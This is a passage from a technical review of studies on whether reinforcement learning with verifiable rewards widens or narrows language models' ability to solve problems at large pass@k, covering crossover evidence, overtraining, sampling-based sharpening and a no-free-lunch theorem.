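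### Different algorithms and longer training

To compare training algorithms under equal conditions, Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They trained on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, with eight rollouts per prompt, and tested the resulting models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The figures are percentages.

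| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
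| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

All six algorithms more than doubled pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems but barely changed pass@256. Yue and colleagues emphasise that each trained model's pass@1 remains far below the base model's pass@256. The gap on these problems is 41 to 45 points, so training made the models reliable on only a small part of what the base model could solve within 256 tries.

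The table also qualifies their statement that base models consistently win at large k. On MATH500 at k = 256, the models trained with each of the six algorithms (counting the 150-step model for GRPO) solved one to six more problems than the base model. Three of the six were also marginally ahead on the Omni-MATH test. At this stage of training, the base model's curve had met those of the trained models but not clearly crossed them.

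The loss became clearer with further training. Between 150 and 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. By the end, the trained model solved about 43 fewer test problems than its base model when each had 256 samples per problem. Pass@256 fell even on the training problems, from 66.3% to 64.3%, while pass@1 on them rose from 26.1% to 42.5%.

### Counting only correct reasoning

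The crossover would mean little if the base model's extra successes at large k were mostly lucky answers. To try to rule this out, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its samples. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one sound chain of thought on 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25.

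For the 2024 AIME, they removed problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Seven of these were problems that the base model solved only rarely. After they excluded one ambiguous case, the base model had a sound chain of reasoning on five of the remaining six, and the trained model had one on four.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. It uses the same estimator as pass@k. If 10 of 1,024 samples have the right answer but only two of those have sound reasoning, pass@100 is about 64% and CoT-Pass@100 is about 19%.

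Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it, at values of k up to 1,024. They could not read that many solutions by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. It checked each chain of thought several times, and they combined its verdicts in three ways, requiring at least one approval, a majority, or unanimity.

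With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model soon produced sound solutions too.

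On Minerva, training brought no improvement even under the stricter count. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the test and the training data, since Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. They may be right, but Yue and colleagues found a base model leading by 9 points on the same benchmark. Bad reasoning therefore explains some of the crossover on the AIME, where answers are easy to guess, but it explains the crossover elsewhere less well.

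The main weakness of the AIME result is its reliance on a judge. As with any verifier, the flawed chains of thought it wrongly accepts matter more as k grows. These false acceptances would probably help the base model, so the fact that it still trails is more convincing. Wrongly rejecting the base model's sound chains would hurt it. Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge could reject a sound but terse solution for skipping steps. Repeating the check averages out random errors but does not remove a consistent preference for the trained model's style.

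Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for correct answers might improve reasoning. Let c be the probability that a chain of thought is correct, α the probability of a right answer after a correct chain, and β the same probability after an incorrect one. The average reward for a prompt is

μ = cα + (1 − c)β

In a large group of rollouts, GRPO's average advantages are then

- correct chains: (α − μ) / σ = (1 − c)(α − β) / σ
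- incorrect chains: (β − μ) / σ = −c(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If α is greater than β, correct chains receive a positive advantage on average and incorrect ones a negative advantage. With c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for example, μ is 0.26 and σ is 0.44, so the advantages are +1.46 and −0.36.

This argument is about averages. An individual rollout that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still gets the full reward, and training can reinforce a model's errors if they produce right answers often enough. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still used flawed reasoning. The argument also doesn't apply to problems where the model never produces a right answer, because every reward in the group is then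 the same.

### Does the trained model solve anything new?

A pass@k curve shows how many problems a model solves but not which ones. In one comparison in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), two models each solved 12 problems but had only 10 in common. Testing whether training produces new solutions therefore requires comparing the models problem by problem.

Yue and colleagues compared, on a small scale, which problems models solved before and after reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with GRPO solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both models solved 19 of these problems, the starting model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one.

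They also used perplexity to test whether the base model would be likely to write the trained model's solutions. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty, and 2 means that the tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between two equally likely options. They sampled 16 solutions from each model for each of two AIME problems. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's more typical solutions.

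Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model. Two problems are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and perplexity does not measure how many samples it would take to find a solution. A text of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10^−79. The model could express the same solution in an enormous number of ways, so its chance of finding the solution is far higher, but how much higher cannot be calculated from perplexity alone. The result does suggest that training did not produce a style of reasoning foreign to the base model.

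The best-known counterclaim came with ProRL, a method for much longer training runs. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore fully. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adds several measures to GRPO to keep the outputs varied, and periodically updates the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift. Its developers reported gains in pass@k, especially on tasks where the starting model was weak.

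Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, later tested the released models with 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and between 1,024 and 16,384 on other tasks. They sorted the questions by which models solved them at least once. The table gives the counts for ProRL's second version.

| Questions solved by | Mathematics | Other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both models | 1,349 | 1,039 | 2,388 |
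| ProRL only | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| starting model only | 62 | 113 | 175 |
| neither | 127 | 666 | 793 |

The starting model solved 75.3% of the questions and ProRL 71.6%. Training lost more than three questions for each one it gained.

The totals combine tasks with very different results. Several of these tasks come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three others, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL's first version stayed ahead up to the largest k that Wu and colleagues plotted.

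Some of the 48 gains may be due to chance. Suppose both models have the same probability p = 1/n of solving a problem on each sample, and each model gets n samples. Then there is about a 23% chance that only the trained model solves it and the same chance that only the starting model does. Chance of this kind affects both counts equally, so it cannot explain the imbalance between 48 and 175. But a few problems solved only by the trained model do not prove that the starting model was unable to solve them.

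With 8,192 samples, the starting model reached 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and ProRL's first version reached 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Some successes may be lucky guesses with so many tries at such short answers, so three extra problems are poor evidence of broader reasoning.

Wu and colleagues found net losses in every other model they tested, some of them small. One 7-billion-parameter model from the AceReason-Nemotron family gained 28 questions and lost 56. Its developers had reported improvements at values of k up to 1,024, especially on LiveCodeBench. Wen and colleagues cite the family as a counterexample to Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Phi4-Reason-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, gained 16 questions and lost 23.

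In most of these models, training rarely produces new solutions and more often loses existing ones, but the claim that it produces no new ones, taken literally, is too strong for these results.

### Cases where the trained model gains at large k

The clearest exception comes from a less familiar kind of task. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications in Lean. A specification defines which inputs to a program are valid and which outputs are correct. Their starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a pass@1 of only 4.5% on their 300 test problems. Fine-tuning on about 19,500 examples raised pass@1 to 18.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65.7%.

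The final model, trained with reinforcement learning, solved more problems than the fine-tuned model at every k tested. At k = 256, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model. It solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. Ten problems went unsolved by both. With only eight samples per problem, the final model solved 88.2%, more than the fine-tuned model did with 256.

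The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, partly because the fine-tuned model had few problems left to solve. If a model fails a problem on all 256 tries, its chance p of solving it on a single try could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. The fine-tuned model might therefore solve some of the 33 problems with a few hundred more samples.

The verifier also isn't fully reliable. It combines executable tests with language models acting as judges, and reviewers confirmed 90 of the 100 passing outputs they examined. Since the training reward used the same kinds of checks, the trained model may have improved at satisfying the judges as well as at writing specifications.

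A larger complication is that the comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, not the original Qwen3.8-27B. Fine-tuning had badly damaged some of the model's other abilities. Its pass@1 on the 2025 AIME fell from 84.1% to 31.0%, then recovered to 69.3% after reinforcement learning on programming tasks. So reinforcement learning can restore abilities that earlier training suppressed, and this might explain some of the gain on specifications too. Testing this would require giving the original model hundreds of attempts at the same problems.

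In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoid this complication by training directly from a base model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening", and argue that each side of the debate had described a real part of the process.

The early rise may not reflect new mathematical knowledge, because a model can solve more problems in 1,024 attempts just by learning to present its answers properly and reason for longer. Base models often ramble or give their answers in an unusable form, and Ring-Zero's reward included a point for following the required format. Tang and colleagues also gradually raised the limit on response length from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens over the first stage of training. The rise still contrasts with the steady fall in pass@256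 that Yue and colleagues saw in their GRPO run.

### Why the studies may disagree

The studies differ in model size, type of task, length of training and which model counts as the starting point.

| Study | Starting model | Tasks | Length of reinforcement learning | Result at large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, own GRPO run | Qwen2.5-7B | competition mathematics | 450 steps | trained model behind, and falling |
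| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | mathematics | an existing DAPO model | crossover in pass@k, but not in CoT-Pass@K on the AIME |
| Wu and colleagues, on ProRL | 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | mathematics, science, code, facts, puzzles | deliberately prolonged | trained model behind overall, ahead on some puzzles |
| Tang and colleagues | 1T base model | mathematics | about 3,600 steps in the first stage | early rise, then level |
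| Wang and colleagues | fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B | formal specifications | 208 steps | trained model ahead |

Training length does not explain which models gained and which lost. ProRL's long runs ended with a net loss, while the 208 steps of training on specifications ended with a large gain, although step counts are not directly comparable because the studies used different batch sizes. Model size alone does not explain the results either. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the 14-billion-parameter models lost less than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, but Yue and colleagues found a large deficit at 32 billion parameters.

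Familiarity with the task fits the results somewhat better. New solutions made up 3.6% of ProRL's successes outside mathematics and only 0.7% within it. After training, OLMo-2-1B, a small model that had left many mathematics problems unsolved, solved 83 new questions, more than any other model in Wu and colleagues' comparison. But it no longer solved 104 that it had solved before, and the leg counting results show that a weak base model can still beat its trained version at large k. Training has more room to find new solutions on tasks the model rarely solves, but it may not find them.

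None of these comparisons covers the strongest proprietary models. Their developers do not release the base models, so outside researchers cannot measure pass@k before and after training.

### Can reinforcement learning add ability?

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods. They suggest that better exploration, larger training runs or repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit, and note that earlier systems learned to play Go and Atari games through reinforcement learning without a pretrained model. Tang and colleagues go further and describe knowledge from pretraining as a rigid upper bound, but their experiments do not test this. A curve could also level off because of the training problems, the reward or the limit on response length.

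The claim is also hard to define, because the base model already gives every possible solution some probability unless the sampling settings exclude it. If training raised a solution's probability from one in a billion to one half, one researcher could call it sharpening because the base model could already produce the solution, while another could call it a new ability because nobody would have found the solution by sampling from the base model.

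Models of the same size can do better with many attempts when trained by other methods, so size is not what limits the models trained by reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate that stronger model's solutions. Its pass@k stayed well above the original model's at every k. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset in two ways, by imitating worked solutions and by DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). The model trained by imitation learned from solutions written by others, while the one trained with DAPO could learn only from its own rollouts.

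Standard RLVR depends on the model's own rollouts, which is the main reason to doubt that it can teach a model to solve a problem it almost never gets right. If p is one in 10,000, a group of 16 rollouts contains a correct one about 0.16% of the time, and otherwise the problem contributes nothing to training. The model would have to improve on it by learning from easier problems.

Giving partial credit can ease this constraint. Wang and colleagues rewarded specifications that passed some of the checks, such as compiling. For their larger model, 37% of the groups on specification tasks contained no fully successful rollout, so the model would have learned nothing from them if only complete success had been rewarded. With partial credit, the rewards differed within 88% of those groups, and the model could learn from the failed attempts that scored higher. They also trained the model to repair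 its own failed attempts using error messages and feedback from the judges. Both changes let a model learn from problems it cannot yet solve, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how much either contributed to the lead at k = 256.

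## Why would training for one correct sample reduce success over many?

When a model becomes less likely to solve a problem it already rarely solved, its pass@1 barely changes, but its pass@k at large k can fall considerably. For example, on a benchmark of two problems, a base model might solve the first on 30% of its samples and the second on 2%. After training, it might solve the first on 90% and the second on 0.1%.

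| k | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.451 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.503 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 0.503 |
| 64 | 0.863 | 0.531 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.613 |

The trained model leads the base model up to k = 6 and trails it from k = 7 onwards. Its lower success rate on the second problem takes less than 0.01 off the average pass@1, while its higher rate on the first adds 0.30. By k = 256 both models almost certainly solve the first problem, so the difference between them comes from the second, which the base model solves 99% of the time and the trained model 23%.

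Maximising pass@1 would allow this trade. But every correct output earns a reward, and nothing in the reward favours getting worse at the second problem, so the trade alone doesn't explain why p would fall on any problem.

### How an update can lower a problem's success rate

Treat each complete output for a prompt as an option with its own adjustable score, and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The gradient of p with respect to the score of output y is then

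π(y) × (r − p)

where r is 1 if y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a prompt has two correct outputs, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.01, so that p = 0.11. The first output's score gets a push of 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 and the second's a push of 0.0089. The common solution gets ten times the push because the model samples it ten times as often. Over many updates it can crowd out the other one.

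This narrowing doesn't reduce pass@k by itself, because pass@k depends only on p, the total probability of all correct outputs, and p rises here. More generally, Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that p would never fall on any prompt if every prompt had its own parameters and training followed the exact gradient.

Real training meets neither condition. It estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group with no correct rollouts. With groups of eight, all the rollouts are wrong 6% of the time on the first problem in the example and 85% of the time on the second.

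The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a method more likely on hundreds of common problems makes it more likely on other problems, including those where it leads to a wrong answer.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses come from these two conditions together. While every sampled solution to a problem fails, updates from easier problems keep changing the parameters, and these updates may make the rare correct solution too unlikely to sample before training has reinforced it.

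### Overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, asked how many updates could raise pass@k at large k. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight rollouts per problem.

If one of the eight rollouts is correct, the simplest estimate of p is 1/8. Pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which falls short of 1 by about 10^−15. Further updates on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call such updates overtraining, and most updates in ordinary RLVR meet this definition.

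The estimate of 1/8 is sometimes too high. A problem with p = 0.002 produces a success in 1.6% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 40%. But the argument still holds on average. With a uniform prior for p, one success in eight implies an expected pass@256 of 99.9%.

Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two benchmarks outside the training set, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Success on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%.

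Saturation explains why these updates don't raise pass@k at k = 256, but not why they lower it. An update on one problem can only hurt the others by changing the parameters they share, and the test results are consistent with this. Chen, Zheng and colleagues drew 256 samples from the base model on each of 976 problems that it had not trained on, and it solved 711. By epoch 20, the trained model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had missed, but failed on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. It never received a reward on any of these problems, so the losses must be side effects of training on others.

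Some of these changes are noise. If p had not changed for a problem with five correct samples, all five would come from the trained model about 3% of the time, and all five from the base model equally often. Only 3 of the 38 gains have five or more correct samples, compared with 32 of the 152 losses, so the evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for gains.

In a separate experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Such groups provide no learning signal in GRPO, but here each wrong output had a reward of −1, so the updates made the sampled wrong answers less likely. This shifted probability to the model's other possible outputs, including rare correct solutions. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks, whereas training only on groups with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

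This does not prove that the model learned to solve problems that the base model could not. When a problem has a pass@256 of 0.99, all eight rollouts still fail 87% of the time, so the groups with no correct rollout included many problems that the model could already solve.

### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Chen, Zheng and colleagues turned this result into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much a small rise in p would add to its pass@k. That amount is the slope k(1 − p)^(k − 1). Since p is unknown, BBG starts from a uniform prior, updates it on m successes in n rollouts, and takes the expected slope:

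weight = k × product over j from 1 to k − 1 of (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j)

With n = 8 and the k = 16 used in training, the weight is 6.0 after no successes, 2.1 after one, 0.66 after two and 0.19 after three. BBG skips problems with four or more successes. It also reduces the contribution of correct outputs to 0.3 of its usual size.

The table compares BBG with REINFORCE, using percentages after 20 epochs.

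| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | BBG, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1, scoring 0.9 to 2.5 points below the best of the other methods on each benchmark. At k = 256 it beat the base model by three problems on the AIME and by almost nothing elsewhere, so it mainly prevented losses. These results come from single runs with one 7-billion-parameter model.

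### Which problems get lost

Zhou looked for the losses among what he calls boundary problems. On these, the base model succeeds on fewer than 10% of single samples but has a pass@256 above 40%, which puts p between about 0.002 and 0.1. Losses are bound to concentrate there somewhat, because a problem with p = 0.5 would have to become almost impossible for the model before all 256 samples failed.

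After GRPO training on Qwen2.5-7B, the model lost an average of 654 boundary problems out of a test set of 3,000, and its pass@256 on boundary problems fell by 39 points. Zhou then modified the training to first draw eight samples per training problem from the base model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets the usual GRPO update. If none is, the update only penalises the model for moving away from the base model on that problem. This cut the number of lost boundary problems to 91.

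A few single-run comparisons tested simpler explanations. A uniform penalty on all problems reduced the fall in pass@256 on boundary problems to 18 points, and leaving the protected problems out of training reduced it to 12. So updates on the hard problems caused part of the fall, but the rest occurred even when the model trained only on easier ones.

Zhou's figures need independent confirmation. Another table in the paper gives an average of 201 lost problems across all categories, which is impossible if it covers the same 3,000 problems. Zhou also describes his first GRPO run as lasting 1,000 steps, but its pass@1 and pass@256 match, to one decimal place on both benchmarks, those Yue and colleagues published for their own run at 150 steps. The counts from the overtraining experiments are safer evidence.

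### Sharpening a base model without training it

If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on outputs the base model already favours, then concentrating it there directly should give similar results. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They raised the base model's probability of each complete output to a power α, rescaled these values to add up to 1, and sampled from the new distribution. Their method uses no verifier, training data or parameter updates.

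Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's probabilities without regard to what follows. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The first start has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. The second has probability 0.6 and six continuations, which give six complete outputs with probability 0.1 each. With α = 4, sampling at the corresponding low temperature produces the second start 84% of the time, since 0.6^4 is about five times 0.4^4. Sampling from the power distribution produces the first start 98% of the time, since its probabilities depend on complete outputs and 0.4^4 is much larger than 6 × 0.1^4.

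Calculating the power distribution exactly requires summing over every possible output. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating part of an output and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Where You Struggle* that this is slow because the procedure spreads computation evenly, while the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the next token is uncertain. A follow-up, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), also reports better results from samplers that target such points.

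Karan and Du report that single samples from the sharpened base model nearly match those from a GRPO-trained model and sometimes beat them. This supports the idea that much of the gain in pass@1 comes from sharpening. But the sharpened model also had higher pass@k than both the GRPO-trained model and the ordinary base model. If that result holds up, sharpening can raise pass@1 without lowering pass@k at large k, and the losses at large k in RLVR must come from something else in the training.

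*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a later, less favourable test of the method on Qwen3-4B-Base with α = 4. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, pass@1 rose from 9.58% to 13.75%, or ten more correct answers out of 240. On 90 earlier AIME problems, pass@1 stayed at 10.00%. The share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, perhaps because repetitive text is very probable under the base model. The success of power sampling therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

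### Why equally hard problems can go opposite ways

Sharpening can also lower p, depending on how probability is distributed among the wrong answers. For example, a base model might have a 10% chance of success on each of two problems, with only one correct output per problem. On the first problem, the remaining 90% is split evenly among 90 wrong outputs, while on the second it all belongs to a single wrong output. Raising each output's probability to the fourth power and renormalizing increases p to 99% on the first problem but reduces it to 0.015% on the second.

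Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found this kind of split after reinforcement learning. On two problems from the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model gave 14 correct answers in 128 samples. ProRL, the model with unusually long training, gave 105 correct answers on one of them and none on the other. Chance cannot explain the gap, because the two halves of ProRL's samples contained 53 and 52 correct answers on the first problem and none on the second.

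The trained model did better on hard problems on average. It never solved 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and these accounted for its whole deficit at large k. On these problems, it kept repeating one wrong answer, often the base model's most frequent one, rather than running out of tokens or failing to answer. When Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model, the trained model still failed on most of them.

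When a problem's correct solution is rare, training may make it several times more common or eliminate it. Elimination is more likely if the problem also has a tempting wrong answer. So difficulty alone does not determine which problems get worse, unlike in the opening example.

Yang also tested whether the crossings in published curves could be noise. Values of pass@k at neighbouring k use the same samples, so separate error bars at each k cannot show whether a crossing is real. His test puts a confidence band around the difference between two curves across all k, and counts a crossing only if the trained model clearly leads at some k and clearly trails at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with output limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing several models. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used, whose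 curves did cross, but the data were too weak to rule out chance.

Output limits can also hide a crossing. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 31% of its samples and its trained version on 12%, which made the base model look worse than it was. Yang therefore ran a test with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, using 1,060 new competition problems and 128 samples for each. The figures are the trained model's lead in percentage points.

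| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossing confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The two 7-billion-parameter models might show a crossing at larger values of k. In a separate experiment on 3,000 problems, Yang trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, and all four fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

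### The no-free-lunch theorem

Liu tries to prove that such losses are unavoidable. His model reduces a language model to a set of solution strategies. Strategy j has a weight w_j, the probability that the language model uses it, and solves problem x with probability q_xj. The weights are the same for every problem, so

p_x = sum over j of w_j × q_xj

Let f_j be strategy j's average success over all problems. Liu shows that an idealised form of reinforcement learning multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(t × f_j), where t measures the amount of training, and then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Strategies that work well on average gain weight, while any strategy with an f_j below the base model's pass@1 loses it.

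For example, suppose 90% of problems need strategy A and 10% need strategy B, each of which always works on its own kind of problem. Strategy C never works. The base model uses A 30% of the time, B 2% and C 68%. With t = 3.4, the weights become 90% for A, 0.4% for B and 10% for C. Pass@1 rises from 0.27 to 0.81, but single-sample success on the rarer kind of problem falls from 2% to 0.4%, and from k = 12 the base model has the higher pass@k. B loses weight because the problems it solves are rarer than A's, even though it never fails on them.

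The theorem concerns what Liu calls a free lunch, a change of weights that raises p on at least one problem and lowers it on none. Suppose one can attach a positive price to every problem so that all strategies have the same total value:

sum over x of price_x × q_xj = the same number for every j

Suppose each problem can be assigned a positive value so that every strategy has the same total value, where each problem contributes its value times p. Shifting weight between strategies then leaves the total unchanged, so a rise in p on one problem must come with a fall on another. Liu proves that such values exist exactly when no shift can raise p on one problem without lowering it on another.

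His first assumption, exclusive specialisation, guarantees this. Under it, every strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, so taking weight from a strategy always lowers the chance of solving those problems.

It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something, as one of Liu's counterexamples shows. The entries are success probabilities.

| Problem | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
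|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Although each strategy is the best on one problem, a good all-round strategy can replace specialists without lowering p on any problem. Moving 6 percentage points of weight from strategy 1 and 4 points from strategy 2 to strategy 3 leaves p unchanged on problem 1 and raises it by 0.2 points on problem 2 and 5 points on problem 3.

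Training can also lower success on some problems without making the pass@k curves cross. Suppose 60% of problems need strategy A and 40% need strategy B, and the base model uses A in 40% of its samples and B in 60%. If training brings both to 50%, success on the problems that need B falls from 60% to 50%. But pass@1 rises from 0.48 to 0.50, and pass@k rises at every larger k too, because the gain is on the problems that were harder for the model.

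To show that the pass@k curves cross, Liu needs his second assumption, fine coverage, which is the assumption that only strategies with an f_j below the base model's pass@1 can solve the hardest problems. Training then reduces the weight of all those strategies, the lowest p falls further, and the base model must have the higher pass@k once k is large enough. In the example with A, B and C, strategy B has an f_j of 0.1, below the base model's pass@1 of 0.27, so fine coverage holds.

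### How often can the curves cross?

Yang proves that the pass@k curves before and after training cross at most once if two conditions hold. The first is that a problem's success rate after training depends only on its success rate before training. The second is that there is a single break-even success rate, above which every problem improves and below which every problem gets worse.

Liu cites an earlier version of this paper, by Yang and Jun Chen, and claims a more general theorem. Two models' pass@k curves can cross no more often than the lead in Cover@τ switches between the models as the threshold τ rises. This follows because pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ whose weights shift towards low thresholds as k grows. Yang's newer version contains the same bound and credits Liu with finding it at the same time.

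The curves can cross more than once even when training preserves the order of difficulty, contrary to what Liu says. Suppose training changes the success rates on three problems from 0.001, 0.05 and 0.3 to 0.002, 0.01 and 0.9. The order is the same, but the trained model's average pass@k is higher than the base model's at k = 1 (0.304 to 0.117), lower at k = 50 (0.497 to 0.657) and higher again at k = 1,000 (0.955 to 0.877). Yang's condition of a single break-even value rules this case out.

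Real training does not satisfy Yang's condition either, since it had opposite effects on the two AIME problems with the same success rate under the base model. The general bound still applies, but it allows the pass@k curves to cross several times if the distributions of success rates do.

### Do Liu's assumptions hold for real models?

Exclusive specialisation is an implausible description of a base model because it leaves out strategies that solve nothing, and base models put much of their probability on such outputs. In the example with A, B and C, training could have taken all the extra weight for A from C and left B alone. The idealised update took some from B anyway, so B's loss came from the update rule and was avoidable. In one of Yang's comparisons, the base model failed to finish 78% of its outputs, and two models trained from it stayed ahead of it at every k up to 128.

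Many problems also have more than one solution method. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, asked a language model to list distinct methods for 1,000 MATH problems and got at least four for every problem. A weaker model may not be able to carry out all of these methods, but the result makes it doubtful that each method solves some problems that no other method can.

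Huang and colleagues find evidence that strategies compete. On MATH-500, an update that reinforced one correct solution usually helped others that used the same method, and had a weak or negative effect on solutions that used a different one. They also prove that, under certain conditions, RLVR concentrates nearly all probability for a problem on one strategy. Both results concern strategies for a single problem, so they do not test Liu's assumption that the same weights apply to all problems.

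Fine coverage is an assumption about the hardest problems, where p is most difficult to measure. Yang found that success on hard problems improves on average, which is evidence against the assumption as a general rule. The small group of lost problems could still make the pass@k curves cross without it.

Liu trained no models. His main empirical example is Zhou's published GRPO curve, where the trained model trails by 0.8 points at k = 256. The standard deviation between Zhou's training runs was 0.7 points, so that gap is poor evidence of a crossing.

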